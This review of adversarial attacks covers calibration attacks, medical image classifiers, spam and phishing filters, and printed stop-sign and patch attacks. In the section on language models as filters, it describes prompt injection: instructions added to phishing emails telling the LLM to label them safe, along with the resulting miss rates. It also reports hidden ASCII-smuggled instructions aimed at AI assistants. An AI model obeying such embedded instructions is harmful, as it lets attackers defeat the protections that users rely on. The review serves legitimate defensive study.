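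Perturbation size here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, the estimated worst-case ECE was 11% for perturbations of size 0.05 and 49% for size 0.5. The usual test allows a change of 8/255 to every value, which gives a size of about 1.7, so these limits are already weak for perturbations much smaller than that. Training on attacks against calibration lowered the estimate at size 0.5 from 49% to 41%, but on ImageNet it changed the result by only 1–2%.

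In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) present a method that needs less computation and works on an already trained model. They tested it on 11 medical image tasks. For each confidence bin, their limit on calibration error under perturbation is the sum of the error on clean images, an allowance for the small sample, and the size of the perturbation multiplied by the steepest slope of the confidence in that bin. With vision transformers and test images similar to those used to calculate the limit, the measured error stayed within it in 90–99% of bins.

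However, the limits were loose. For the two smaller transformers, they differed from the measured error by 0.32 to 0.50 on average, on a scale where the error can't exceed 1. On images from a different distribution, the limits for a ResNet-18 held in only 23–57% of bins. The method also uses the slope at the original image, but the slope can change as the image changes. Softmax is almost flat near a confidence of 1, so the slope there may badly understate how far a larger perturbation could lower the score.

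### Other ways to express doubt

A model can express doubt by giving several possible answers. Conformal prediction produces a set of answers large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that makes these sets larger and therefore less useful, since a doctor learns nothing from the set "benign or malignant". *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) reports that the chosen rate doesn't hold under attack, and derives new worst-case limits for networks whose output can change by only a limited amount for a given change in input.

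Some systems learn which cases to pass to which expert. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) presents attacks that significantly degrade such systems and a more robust method for allocating cases.

Language models can state their confidence in words, and attacks can lower this stated confidence. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), such attacks made GPT-4's calibration worse in most cases but sometimes appeared to improve Llama-3 70B's, probably because that model was overconfident to begin with. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a stricter test on models that answer questions about images, in which the attack changed the confidence but left every character of the answer the same. None of the confidence measures tested was both informative and robust.

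### Medical images

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) attacked three classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma. The classifiers' accuracy on clean images was between 88% and 95%. White-box perturbations too small to see reduced it to zero, with an average confidence of 100%. Transfer attacks reduced it to between 0.01% and 38%, with an average confidence of 91–93%. A hospital that sent only cases with confidence under 0.9 to a doctor would therefore have missed many of the errors. An attacker can also defeat such a rule by lowering confidence in correct answers.

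The following year, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) brought the problem to a wider audience with *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, published in *Science*. In their example, a classifier labelled an image of a harmless mole benign with more than 99% confidence, then malignant with 100% confidence after an invisible change to the image. They saw a motive for such attacks in American medical billing, where an insurer might require a classifier's result before paying for surgery. They acknowledged that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind in health care, but noted that doctors already choose billing codes with insurers' software in mind. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, replied that such inputs can resemble the workarounds people use to correct a system's mistakes, and that the article's remedies might do more harm than good.

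Later studies confirm that medical models are fragile. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites tests in which pixel changes of about one step on the 0 to 255 scale cut accuracy to 25.6% for CT scans, 23.9% for mammograms and 6.4% for MRI. *LatAtk* cites a finding by Ma and colleagues that medical images are easier to attack than ordinary photographs, but that the attacks are easier to detect. Most of this research measures how often models are wrong, while Fillioux and colleagues study confidence.

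### Whether an attacker has easier options

To perturb a scan, an outsider has to get access to it before the classifier processes it. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) lists ways to do this, such as breaking into the image-processing system or changing files in transit. But anyone with that much access could carry out simpler attacks. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2026 scan of the internet that found 3,979 medical image services that used no encryption and accepted connections without checking who was connecting. Where such a service has no further controls, an intruder can plant false records. The researchers didn't try this or open any patient's files. In 2024, ransomware attackers, who didn't need to know anything about a classifier, forced hospitals to cancel procedures.

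This objection seems decisive when the attacker is an outsider who just wants to overload a hospital's doctors. Emde and colleagues suggest that an attacker might disturb a model's calibration so that its operators notice and withdraw it, but ransomware causes more disruption and brings in money. A confidence attack would not have the advantage of going unnoticed, because the hospital would soon see that referrals had risen from 150 a day to 700.

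The objection is weaker for a clinic that wants to cheat an insurer, since the clinic takes the pictures itself and doesn't have to break in. It could send a picture of another patient's mole, but Finlayson and colleagues argue that medical images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could check them against earlier pictures of the same patient. A perturbed picture of the patient's own mole would pass that check. The clinic would usually want a confident wrong answer, though, and lower confidence would help only if it sent the claim to a person who was more likely to approve it.

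In the *Science* article, Finlayson and colleagues propose storing a digital fingerprint of each image when it is captured. Checking the file that reaches the classifier against this fingerprint would expose perturbed and swapped scans, if the change came after capture and the attacker couldn't alter the fingerprint.

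## Spam and phishing filters

Anyone can send an email and choose every word of it, whereas an outsider who wants to alter a hospital scan has to get into the hospital's systems. Real attackers have been targeting mail filters for more than twenty years.

### How a filter adds up words

Many early statistical filters used a method called naive Bayes. During training, the filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. For a new message, it then computes

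log-odds of spam = ln(P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + the sum, over the words in the message, of ln(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate))

The first term depends on how much of all mail is spam. In the second, P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. A word found in 4% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail adds ln 4, or about 1.4, while a word equally common in both adds nothing. The method is called "naive" because it treats the words in each kind of mail as independent. This assumption is false, since first names tend to come with surnames, but it lets the filter add up the weights.

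The logistic function turns log-odds into a confidence. Suppose a message scores +4, which gives a 98% confidence that it is spam. The sender keeps the original text and adds ten innocuous words with a weight of −0.5 each, so each is about 1.65 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. The score falls by 5, to −1, and the confidence falls to 27%.

### What a small change means in a text

Words can't be changed by small percentages the way pixel brightness can. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, point out that people usually notice even small changes to a text, and that such changes can alter its meaning. The sender can only make changes that let the message still achieve its purpose with the reader. Ten stray words at the bottom may barely interfere with that purpose, even if every recipient notices them, while removing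 the product's name from an advertisement changes only a word or two but ruins the message.

This limit leaves a spammer with few options against a word-based filter. *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) lists only two: adding more good words or using fewer bad ones. Graham, a programmer who helped popularize Bayesian filters, was not very worried and reported a filtering rate of over 99.7% on his own email.

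Graham argued in 2002 that spammers couldn't know which words to add, because the most innocent words in a person's mail, such as friends' names and terms from work, differ from one recipient to the next. This argument is good when a filter is trained on one person's mail, but much weaker when a large provider trains a filter on everyone's mail, because the same innocent words then work for every recipient.

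*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes tests of whether adding words to spam can get it past a Bayesian filter. John Graham-Cumming, who worked on a Bayesian filter called POPFile, ran the tests for a talk at the 2004 Spam Conference at MIT. Adding random words hardly worked, and the filter let through only 0.04% of the altered messages. A second attack used feedback about which messages had arrived. After 10,000 messages to a single user, it had found a small set of words that could get spam through. Graham-Cumming considered this attack impractical, and a mail program that doesn't load remote images cuts off the feedback.

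Other early tests of passive attacks, in which the spammer gets no feedback, gave conflicting results. In a 2004 study by Wittel and Wu, added words got spam past the SpamBayes filter but not past CRM-114. Critics objected that the test messages had very little header information (such as technical details about the sender), which real filters use heavily.

### The filter and the spammer as players in a game

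*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game in which the spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses one point for each word added or replaced. Changing more than 20 words is therefore never worthwhile. In another version, the spammer loses points per character and can change up to 200 characters. The filter gains points for correct answers and loses them for errors, with a much larger penalty for blocking legitimate mail than for missing spam.

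The spammer moves first and looks for the smallest set of changes that gets a message past an ordinary naive Bayes filter. In response, the filter takes each harmless-looking message and adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into it. The list of possible originals is shortened because the spammer makes no unnecessary changes. If a message would still pass without a certain innocuous word, the spammer wouldn't have added that word.

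Dalvi and colleagues tested this on messages to a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam and 2,412 legitimate. These are the numbers of spam messages missed with the lowest of their three penalties for blocking legitimate mail:

| What the spammer may do | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Add words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, paying by length | 477 | 94 |
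| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Once the spammer could add words, the ordinary filter missed every spam message, while the filter built to account for this did as well as if there had been no attack. The new filter also blocked fewer legitimate messages than the ordinary one, which blocked two. It blocked none when the spammer added words and one when the spammer used synonyms.

These results are impressive, but they depend on assumptions that favor the filter. Each player knows the other's costs. The spammer also knows the ordinary filter completely, always makes the lowest-cost change and doesn't suspect that the filter has adapted. The filter's inferences fail against a spammer who is wasteful or badly informed.

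Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds. When the spammer could add words, the filter's score kept alternating between two values. The spammer adds words that look innocent, and they turn up in so much spam that the filter stops treating them as innocent. The spammer then drops them, they become rare in spam again, and the filter goes back to treating them as innocent.

### Good-word attacks

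A real spammer doesn't have a copy of the filter's weights. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier, and showed how an attacker could learn enough about a linear classifier from its answers to attack it. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, published the same year, they measured how many words a spammer has to add to get spam through.

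They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both give each word a weight, but the maximum entropy filter chooses its weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

| What the attacker has | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
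| No access to the filter | 112 | 149 |
| About 3,000–4,000 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| About 60,000–70,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

The figures in the first row are the attacker's best case. They come from two different collections of ordinary English, and the collection that worked best against one filter worked worst against the other, so an attacker with no feedback wouldn't know which to use. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained them.

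Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But it relied more heavily on its strongest words. Adding the word it most associated with legitimate mail moved a typical blocked message 63% of the way to being accepted, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek trained a version with smaller weights, the attacker needed 60–100% more words. That version was still easier to evade than naive Bayes, and they expected that shrinking the weights further would make the filter less accurate on ordinary mail.

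Both filters blocked 10% of the mail that users had labelled legitimate, far more than most people would accept, though some of those labels were wrong. When Lowd and Meek briefly tried a rate of 5%, the filters became more vulnerable. This makes sense, because a spammer doesn't have to change a message as much to get it past a filter that needs stronger evidence to block it.

They also considered partly randomizing the filter's answers to confuse an attacker who sends test messages, but doubted that this would help much. The attacker could average out the noise by sending more messages, and the operator would be deliberately adding errors to the filter.

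### Neural filters

A neural filter can use word order and context, so an added word doesn't have one fixed weight. Hotoğlu and colleagues tested six such filters on three public mail collections (SpamAssassin, Enron and TREC 2007). The first is a dense network. The second, a convolutional network (CNN), looks at short runs of words, and the third, an LSTM, reads the words in order and keeps a running memory. The fourth adds attention, which gives some words more influence, to an LSTM. The last two are transformers, which relate every word to every other. One of these, DistilBERT, had already been trained on a large amount of general text.

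This table gives their percentage accuracy on the Enron collection, where about half of the test messages were spam. In the character and word columns, the attack targeted words based on how strongly the LSTM filter associated them with spam.

| Filter | Unaltered | Characters inserted | Words made unrecognizable | Synonyms | Legitimate sentences added to spam | New emails by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
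| LSTM | 98.6 | 64.4 | 55.4 | 96.3 | 98.4 | 45.6 |
| Dense | 98.4 | 79.4 | 81.1 | 96.8 | 91.2 | 32.2 |
| CNN | 98.9 | 77.1 | 88.8 | 97.1 | 59.3 | 39.5 |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1 | 79.9 | 76.3 | 97.4 | 95.9 | 39.8 |
| Transformer | 97.2 | 85.4 | 85.6 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 39.6 |
| DistilBERT | 97.3 | 63.7 | 55.4 | 93.8 | 92.2 | 71.0 |

The attack's effect depends heavily on which words it alters. With two other ways of choosing words, making them unrecognizable left the LSTM at 82–87% and DistilBERT at about 90%, instead of 55% for both. DistilBERT's fall to 55% also shows that the attack can transfer between models, since it picked its words using a different network. Results on the other two collections were broadly similar, though the attacks did less damage on TREC 2007, where they altered a smaller share of the words.

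The largest falls in the word column come from changes that could ruin the message. A spam email whose most spam-like words have become unrecognizable may no longer work as an advertisement, and Hotoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify whether an altered email is still spam. Synonyms are much more likely to preserve the meaning, but they produced falls of only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. The synonym attack by Dalvi and colleagues was far more effective, but their spammer knew the filter's weights and could pick the most useful synonyms. Hotoğlu and colleagues also note that many of the words they selected had no synonym, so the messages changed very little.

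The sentence results are less reliable. The CNN's 59.3% contradicts the preprint's comment that all the models resisted this change. Elsewhere in the same results, one filter's counts for every kind of answer are identical to another filter's under a different change, which looks like a copying error. The preprint is also inconsistent about whether the attacks mostly caused missed spam or blocked legitimate mail. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2026) state in the abstract of the journal version that word and sentence changes markedly increase missed spam.

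The last column shows how the filters handled entirely new emails, rather than small changes to existing ones. Hotoğlu and colleagues call this a paragraph-level attack. They used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, to write 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails from scratch. Five of the six filters scored below the 50% that a filter would get by calling every email spam. The filters had been trained on old mail, much of it from one company, and they failed on new mail of both kinds. This is a serious weakness, but the difference between the old and new mail can explain it without an attacker.

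### Training on attacked mail

Adversarial training adds attacked examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. Lowd and Meek tried a simple form of it in 2005, which they called retraining. Before retraining, good-word attacks made the naive Bayes filter block 63–87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter more than 99% less. They then added several copies of the attacked spam to the training data to give it more weight. The retrained filters blocked attacked spam about as well as the original filters had blocked ordinary spam, with differences of at most 1.4%. They also blocked slightly more ordinary spam than before.

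The gain was large, and ordinary spam detection didn't suffer. But the attacked messages used for training and testing drew on the same lists of 1,000 words, and a real spammer would look for new ones. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that the defence depends on operators retraining a filter faster than spammers can find new words, which they "assume (and hope!)" is possible.

Chiper and Ionescu (2025), in *Every Character Counts*, studied small neural networks that read phishing emails one character at a time. Such a network can pick up odd spellings that a word-based filter would treat as unknown words. For adversarial training, they altered characters in copies of 40% of the phishing emails in the training set and added the copies to the set. After ordinary training, their best network was 97.7% accurate on clean mail and 96.0% accurate when the phishing emails in the test were attacked. After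 adversarial training, it was 98.6% accurate on attacked mail. For the second-best network, the three figures were 96.6%, 96.0% and 98.1%.

Surprisingly, both networks did better on attacked mail after adversarial training than they had originally done on clean mail. One possible reason is that Chiper and Ionescu altered only phishing emails, so scrambled spelling became a sign of phishing and a network could score well by detecting the attack itself. Such a network might flag a legitimate email full of typing errors as phishing. The researchers don't report how the adversarially trained networks did on clean mail, so any loss of accuracy there is unknown. They also used the same four kinds of character change in training and testing, so it is unknown whether the training helps against new attacks.

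They also report inconsistent figures for their third network, with an accuracy of 93.7% on clean mail but a weighted recall of 75.8%. Weighted recall is the share of each class that the network gets right, averaged by class size, so it should equal accuracy.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *PEEK*, approached carry-over differently, by training detectors on a wider range of phishing. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a now outdated language model, to write new phishing emails. *PEEK* uses "adversarial training" in a different sense, for a contest in which one network writes emails and another tries to tell them from real ones. ChatGPT then checked the emails, and the share it accepted as phishing rose from 21.4% to 84.8%.

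Detectors trained on these emails reached an accuracy of over 88%, and 70% under attack. Chen and colleagues report that the emails improved robustness more than two earlier sets of machine-written phishing did. This is better evidence that robustness carries over than a test that uses the same kind of change in training and testing, because the detectors learned from new emails and not just from altered copies of old ones. The 70% is far below the 98.6% that Chiper and Ionescu report. The two studies used different data and attacks, but the gap is a reason to be careful with robustness figures from a single familiar attack.

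### Language models on both sides

A language model can reword a whole phishing email in polished business English while keeping its request. This removes many of the clumsy phrases that filters learn to recognize and may also make the email more convincing to the reader. Chen and colleagues found that their machine-written phishing emails used less urgent language, which could make recipients less wary.

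In *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*, Liu and Stirewalt of Washington State University tested a DistilBERT filter on phishing emails rewritten by an LLM, using a collection of about 82,000 emails. The filter detected 99.7% of the original phishing emails but only 88.0% of the rewritten ones. Adding harmless words lowered detection less, to 95.9% or 99.0% depending on where the words went. Their position would make no difference to a naive Bayes filter, which only adds up the weights of the words.

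Language models can also serve as filters, with no training on labelled mail. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails. The models classified 95%, 94% and 88% of them correctly, respectively. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these results are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

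The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite phishing emails that all three models had classified correctly. Of 189 rewritten emails, 8 got past GPT-4o (4.2%), 24 got past Claude Sonnet 4 (12.7%) and none got past Grok-3. In another of their tests, Grok-3 wrongly flagged 24.1% of legitimate English emails, compared with 10.0% for GPT-4o and 2.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. This makes Grok-3's perfect score less impressive, because a model that often labels mail as phishing will naturally miss less of it.

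Harmless changes also caused errors. When Hasan and colleagues translated the legitimate emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, the average share wrongly flagged rose from 2.4% to 24.1% for Claude Sonnet 4, to 43.3% for Grok-3, and to only 13.7% for GPT-4o. The test had just 170 legitimate emails per language, but Claude's increase is too large to put down to chance.

Unlike filters that count words, filters built on language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in an email. Hasan and colleagues took the 1,000 original phishing emails and added a sentence to each, telling the model to classify the email as safe. GPT-4o then missed 4.2% of them, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 1.3% and Grok-3 missed 12.3%. These figures seem to include emails that the models would have missed anyway, and Grok-3 misclassified about 12% of all the emails without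 the instruction. The test therefore doesn't show how much effect the instruction had, if any.

A second test added six kinds of instruction to each of the 189 rewritten emails. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 2.9% of the resulting emails, down from 12.7% without instructions. GPT-4o's miss rate fell from 4.2% to 1.1%. Apparently the instructions often made the emails easier to detect. But Grok-3, which had caught all the rewritten emails, missed 1.6% when they included instructions.

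Language models are also slower and more expensive to run than small filters. Chiper and Ionescu compared their best network with Llama 3.2, a small and now superseded language model, on 1,000 attacked emails. The network got 94.9% right and took about 9 milliseconds per email on a laptop, while Llama 3.2 got 76.8% right and took 7.6 seconds per email. The comparison favours the network because it had trained on many such emails, while Llama 3.2 had only instructions and a few examples.

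### Hidden text in 2026

Senders who hide the added words from the reader can add as many as they like without spoiling the message. Security companies reported frequent use of this technique in 2026. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) gives the company's own count of more than one million phishing attacks since April that used hidden text to mislead both traditional and AI-based filters. Underhill (2026), in *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting*, quotes a Barracuda analyst who recommends that filters identify hidden content and focus on what the recipient sees.

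*ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes invisible characters that had become known as a way to hide instructions to AI models. Microsoft's researchers were searching email for such instructions and instead found phishing messages about money that used the characters to disguise words from filters. According to Microsoft (2026), daily detections rose from a few thousand to a peak of over 2.3 million messages on 11 February. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Barracuda had found phishing emails that did contain hidden instructions, designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants.

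These companies sell protection against the attacks they describe. Graham-Cumming noticed in 2006 that companies with non-Bayesian filters said added words could defeat Bayesian ones, while makers of Bayesian filters said the opposite. The new figures are probably accurate counts of the messages the companies detected, but they are not success rates, because they don't show how many messages got past a filter that would have stopped them without the hidden text.

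A filter that checks for hidden text can also treat it as evidence of spam. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, based on more than a year of observation, reports that hidden content is far more common in spam and other email threats than in legitimate mail. If hidden text were 20 times as common in spam, for example, finding it would add ln 20, or about 3, to the log-odds of spam. The message that ten innocuous words had brought down to −1 would go back up to about +2, or an 88% probability of spam.

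## From digital images to printed signs and stickers

Unlike an email, which a mail filter receives exactly as the sender wrote it, a sticker on a stop sign reaches a model only as part of a photograph. The attacker controls neither the camera nor the weather, and printing, light, distance, angle, the lens, compression and resizing can all alter the pattern before the model receives it.

### From the sign to the pixels

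A printer can't reproduce every colour in a digital image, and it gets many others slightly wrong. A perturbation with a bound of 8/255 changes colour values by at most about 3%, so a printing error of the same size can cancel it. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) calls printing distortion the major obstacle to attacks with such small perturbations. In its tests on six printed images, ordinary gradient attacks with bounds of up to 16/255 failed when the prints were photographed. Attacks that used the classifier's outputs on actual photographs often reduced accuracy to zero, but they worked poorly on the digital files.

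Changes in light do less damage to the perturbation. If brighter light adds 20 to every pixel value, the difference between the altered and unaltered sign stays the same. If contrast falls to 80%, a difference of 8 shrinks only to 6.4. Glare is worse because it can push pixels to their maximum value and erase the pattern.

A camera records less detail on a sign from farther away. If a sign is 64 pixels wide in a picture taken from 10 metres, it is 16 pixels wide from 40 metres. Each pixel in the second picture covers the area of 16 pixels in the first and records roughly their average. If a perturbation brightens half of those 16 pixels by 8 and darkens the other half by 8, the average change is zero. A coarser pattern that brightens all 16 by 8 still changes the new pixel by about 8.

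The other steps also tend to harm fine patterns most. Viewing the sign at an angle squeezes the pattern in one direction and shifts it relative to the pixel grid. An imperfectly focused lens blends neighbouring points, and the camera's sensor adds random noise. JPEG compression saves space largely by discarding fine detail. Software then crops the picture and resizes it to the model's input size, which often averages pixels again.

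Kurakin and colleagues simulated several of these effects one at a time on 1,000 images. Changing brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the successful attacks for two of their three methods, and fewer than 20% for the third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more, up to 80–90% of the attacks that had used many small steps.

### The dispute over moving cameras

When Kurakin and colleagues photographed real prints in 2016, they used a phone indoors and pointed it almost straight at the page. Markers in the corners let software straighten and crop the pictures. These are the results with a bound of 16/255 and about 100 randomly chosen images per attack:

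| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographs of them | Attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Several steps, towards any wrong answer | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Several steps, towards the least likely answer | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The last column gives the share of successful attacks that stopped working once printed and photographed. For comparison, the classifier correctly classified 71–80% of the photographs of unaltered images.

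The attack that was most effective on the digital files was the least effective after printing. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attacks with several steps find subtler patterns, which printing and photography are more likely to destroy. When the researchers printed only images that the classifier had misclassified in digital form with a confidence of at least 0.8, printing and photography undid 60.0% and 87.5% of the two multi-step attacks, higher rates than for random images.

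Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a car's camera moves. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, the YOLO detector found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by a multi-step attack. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones. The attack had almost no effect at the longer distance, but this is weak evidence because the detector missed most of the unaltered signs too.

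A one-step attack computed on a separate sign classifier had more effect on the YOLO detector from further away. At half a metre, YOLO found 67% of the unaltered signs and 47% of the altered ones. At 1.5 metres, it found 30% of the unaltered signs and only 7% of the altered ones. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the attack's coarser pattern, which showed up better from a distance. They claim that any given pattern works only over a limited range of distances, which an approaching car soon leaves.

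They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. In one run, the detector misidentified an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the others. A majority vote over recent frames would have corrected that error. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could make a pattern that worked in most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might prove to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

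Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that such patterns exist. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for one altered object that works on average over many views. It chooses x′ to maximize

E[log P(y′ | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here x is the original image or surface pattern and x′ is the altered one. Each t is one way of viewing it, such as from a certain angle in dim light, and E is the average over a chosen range of views. P is the model's confidence in y′, the wrong answer the attacker wants. The second term penalizes visible changes, where d measures how different the two versions look in the same view and λ sets the weight of this penalty. In practice, the computer estimates both averages from a random sample of views.

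Suppose an attacker compares two equally visible patterns in four views. With the first, the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer is 0.99 in three views and 0.01 in the fourth. With the second, it is 0.6 in all four. The first has the higher average confidence (0.745), but the logarithm heavily penalizes the view where it fails, so its average logarithm is −1.16, compared with −0.51 for the second. The method therefore selects the second pattern, which produces the wrong answer in every view.

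Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that they wanted an image classifier to label as a rifle, and a baseball that they wanted it to label as an espresso. They photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball as an espresso in 59 and correctly in 10. It had labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. The printer's colours were noticeably wrong, but the researchers had included random colour errors in the average.

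A pattern that must work in more views generally has to be more visible. In simulations, the average change per pixel was about a hundred times as large for solid objects seen from any side as for flat images that were only moved, resized, slightly rotated and made lighter or noisier. The method also doesn't guarantee that the pattern will work in views outside the chosen range.

This answer was convincing for angle and lighting, but less so for distance. For the two printed objects, the longest simulated camera distance was only 20% greater than the shortest, whereas a car films the same sign from far down the road and then from a few metres away.

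### Why physical attacks use visible patches

A vandal can alter a sign but not the whole street scene, and the change has to be strong enough for a camera to record. Both restrictions favour large changes to a small area.

The linear stop sign classifier with 3,072 inputs shows why this can work. Changing every input by 8/255 lowered its score by 2.89. Changing a twentieth of the inputs by 20 times as much, or about 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, has the same effect if those inputs can change that much without leaving the scale. A sticker that turns white into black changes them even more. Its large blocks of colour also survive blurring and averaging much better than faint noise does.

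*Adversarial Patch* (2017), by Brown and colleagues, describes a printable pattern that an attacker can put next to any object without knowing what else will be in the picture. The patch affects the classifier's output more than the other objects do, so the classifier gives the answer the attacker chose. People can easily notice the patch but may not realize that it is an attack.

Besides opaque stickers, physical attacks can use projectors, lasers, reflected light, shadows, patterns resembling rust or snow, or translucent stickers on the camera itself (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *The Outline of Deception*). Attacks with light leave no trace, but they need equipment near the road and suitable lighting.

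### The stickered stop sign

The best-known physical attack comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues. They too looked for a pattern that worked on average over many views, but they included real photographs of signs because simulations may miss some physical effects. They changed only the sign itself and shaped some of the changes like graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring.

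They trained two small classifiers and attacked them with full knowledge of both. One recognized 17 kinds of American road sign and was 91% accurate. The other, trained mainly on German signs with American stop signs added, was 95.7% accurate. In the lab test, they photographed a sign from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees. In the drive-by test, they filmed it from a car that started about 250 feet away and travelled at up to 20 miles an hour, then classified every tenth frame.

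The table shows how often the classifier gave the particular speed limit that the researchers had chosen.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Lab | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American signs | 66.7% | – |
| Abstract black and white stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

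In the lab, the American classifier's confidence in "stop" was never above 0.31 with the abstract stickers. In 4 of the 15 positions, its confidence in "speed limit" was also below 0.5, so a system with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would have reported no sign.

These success rates depend on how the pictures were cropped. The researchers cropped each one by hand so that the sign filled the frame as it had when they computed the stickers. With looser, partly random crops, the abstract stickers produced the chosen speed limit less often, 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. The classifiers still misread the stop sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

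In October 2017, Lu and colleagues argued that cropping images closely and then resizing them removes most of the effect of distance and angle, which the experiment was meant to test. They also pointed out that the classifiers worked on pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels. YOLO bases each prediction on at least 64 by 64 pixels, four times as many, and can also use the sign's surroundings. These differences fit their finding that the same stickers did not fool standard detectors.

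Two months later, three of the same researchers reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) that they had fooled two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including with physical objects. They called the result surprising and noted that it took large perturbations.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) improved on the stop sign attack so that detectors would overlook the sign. YOLO v2 missed the altered signs in over 85% of video frames in the lab. In a transfer test, a poster fooled Faster R-CNN in 85.9% of frames in the lab but only 40.2% outdoors.

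If a car classifies a sign by majority vote over several frames, the difference between 85.9% and 40.2% could decide whether an attack succeeds. If each of 15 frames had an independent 40.2% chance of being misclassified, a majority would be wrong only about 22% of the time. At 85.9%, a majority would be wrong almost every time. But neighbouring frames look alike, so errors come in runs. An attack that worked in 40% of the video's frames might fail throughout the distant part of the approach and succeed throughout the last few metres, or the reverse, and the average doesn't show which.

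### Cars seen from above

Patches are harder to use against detectors on aircraft and drones, because the target is small in the picture and its size varies. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a drone to film a Jeep driving in the California desert, with and without printed patches in the scene. They recorded 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres), and ran four versions of Faster R-CNN on them. The sun caused glare, and dust and trees partly hid the Jeep. The researchers found the patches "entirely ineffective" and concluded that such attacks were not a serious threat to overhead detectors, at least with the models and methods of the time.

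A year earlier, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They measured objectness, a detector's score for how likely a box is to contain an object. In one example, cars in a car park scored over 0.9 without patches, but two scored 0.315 and 0.396 with printed patches on their roofs. Both cars would go undetected at the researchers' detection threshold of 0.5.

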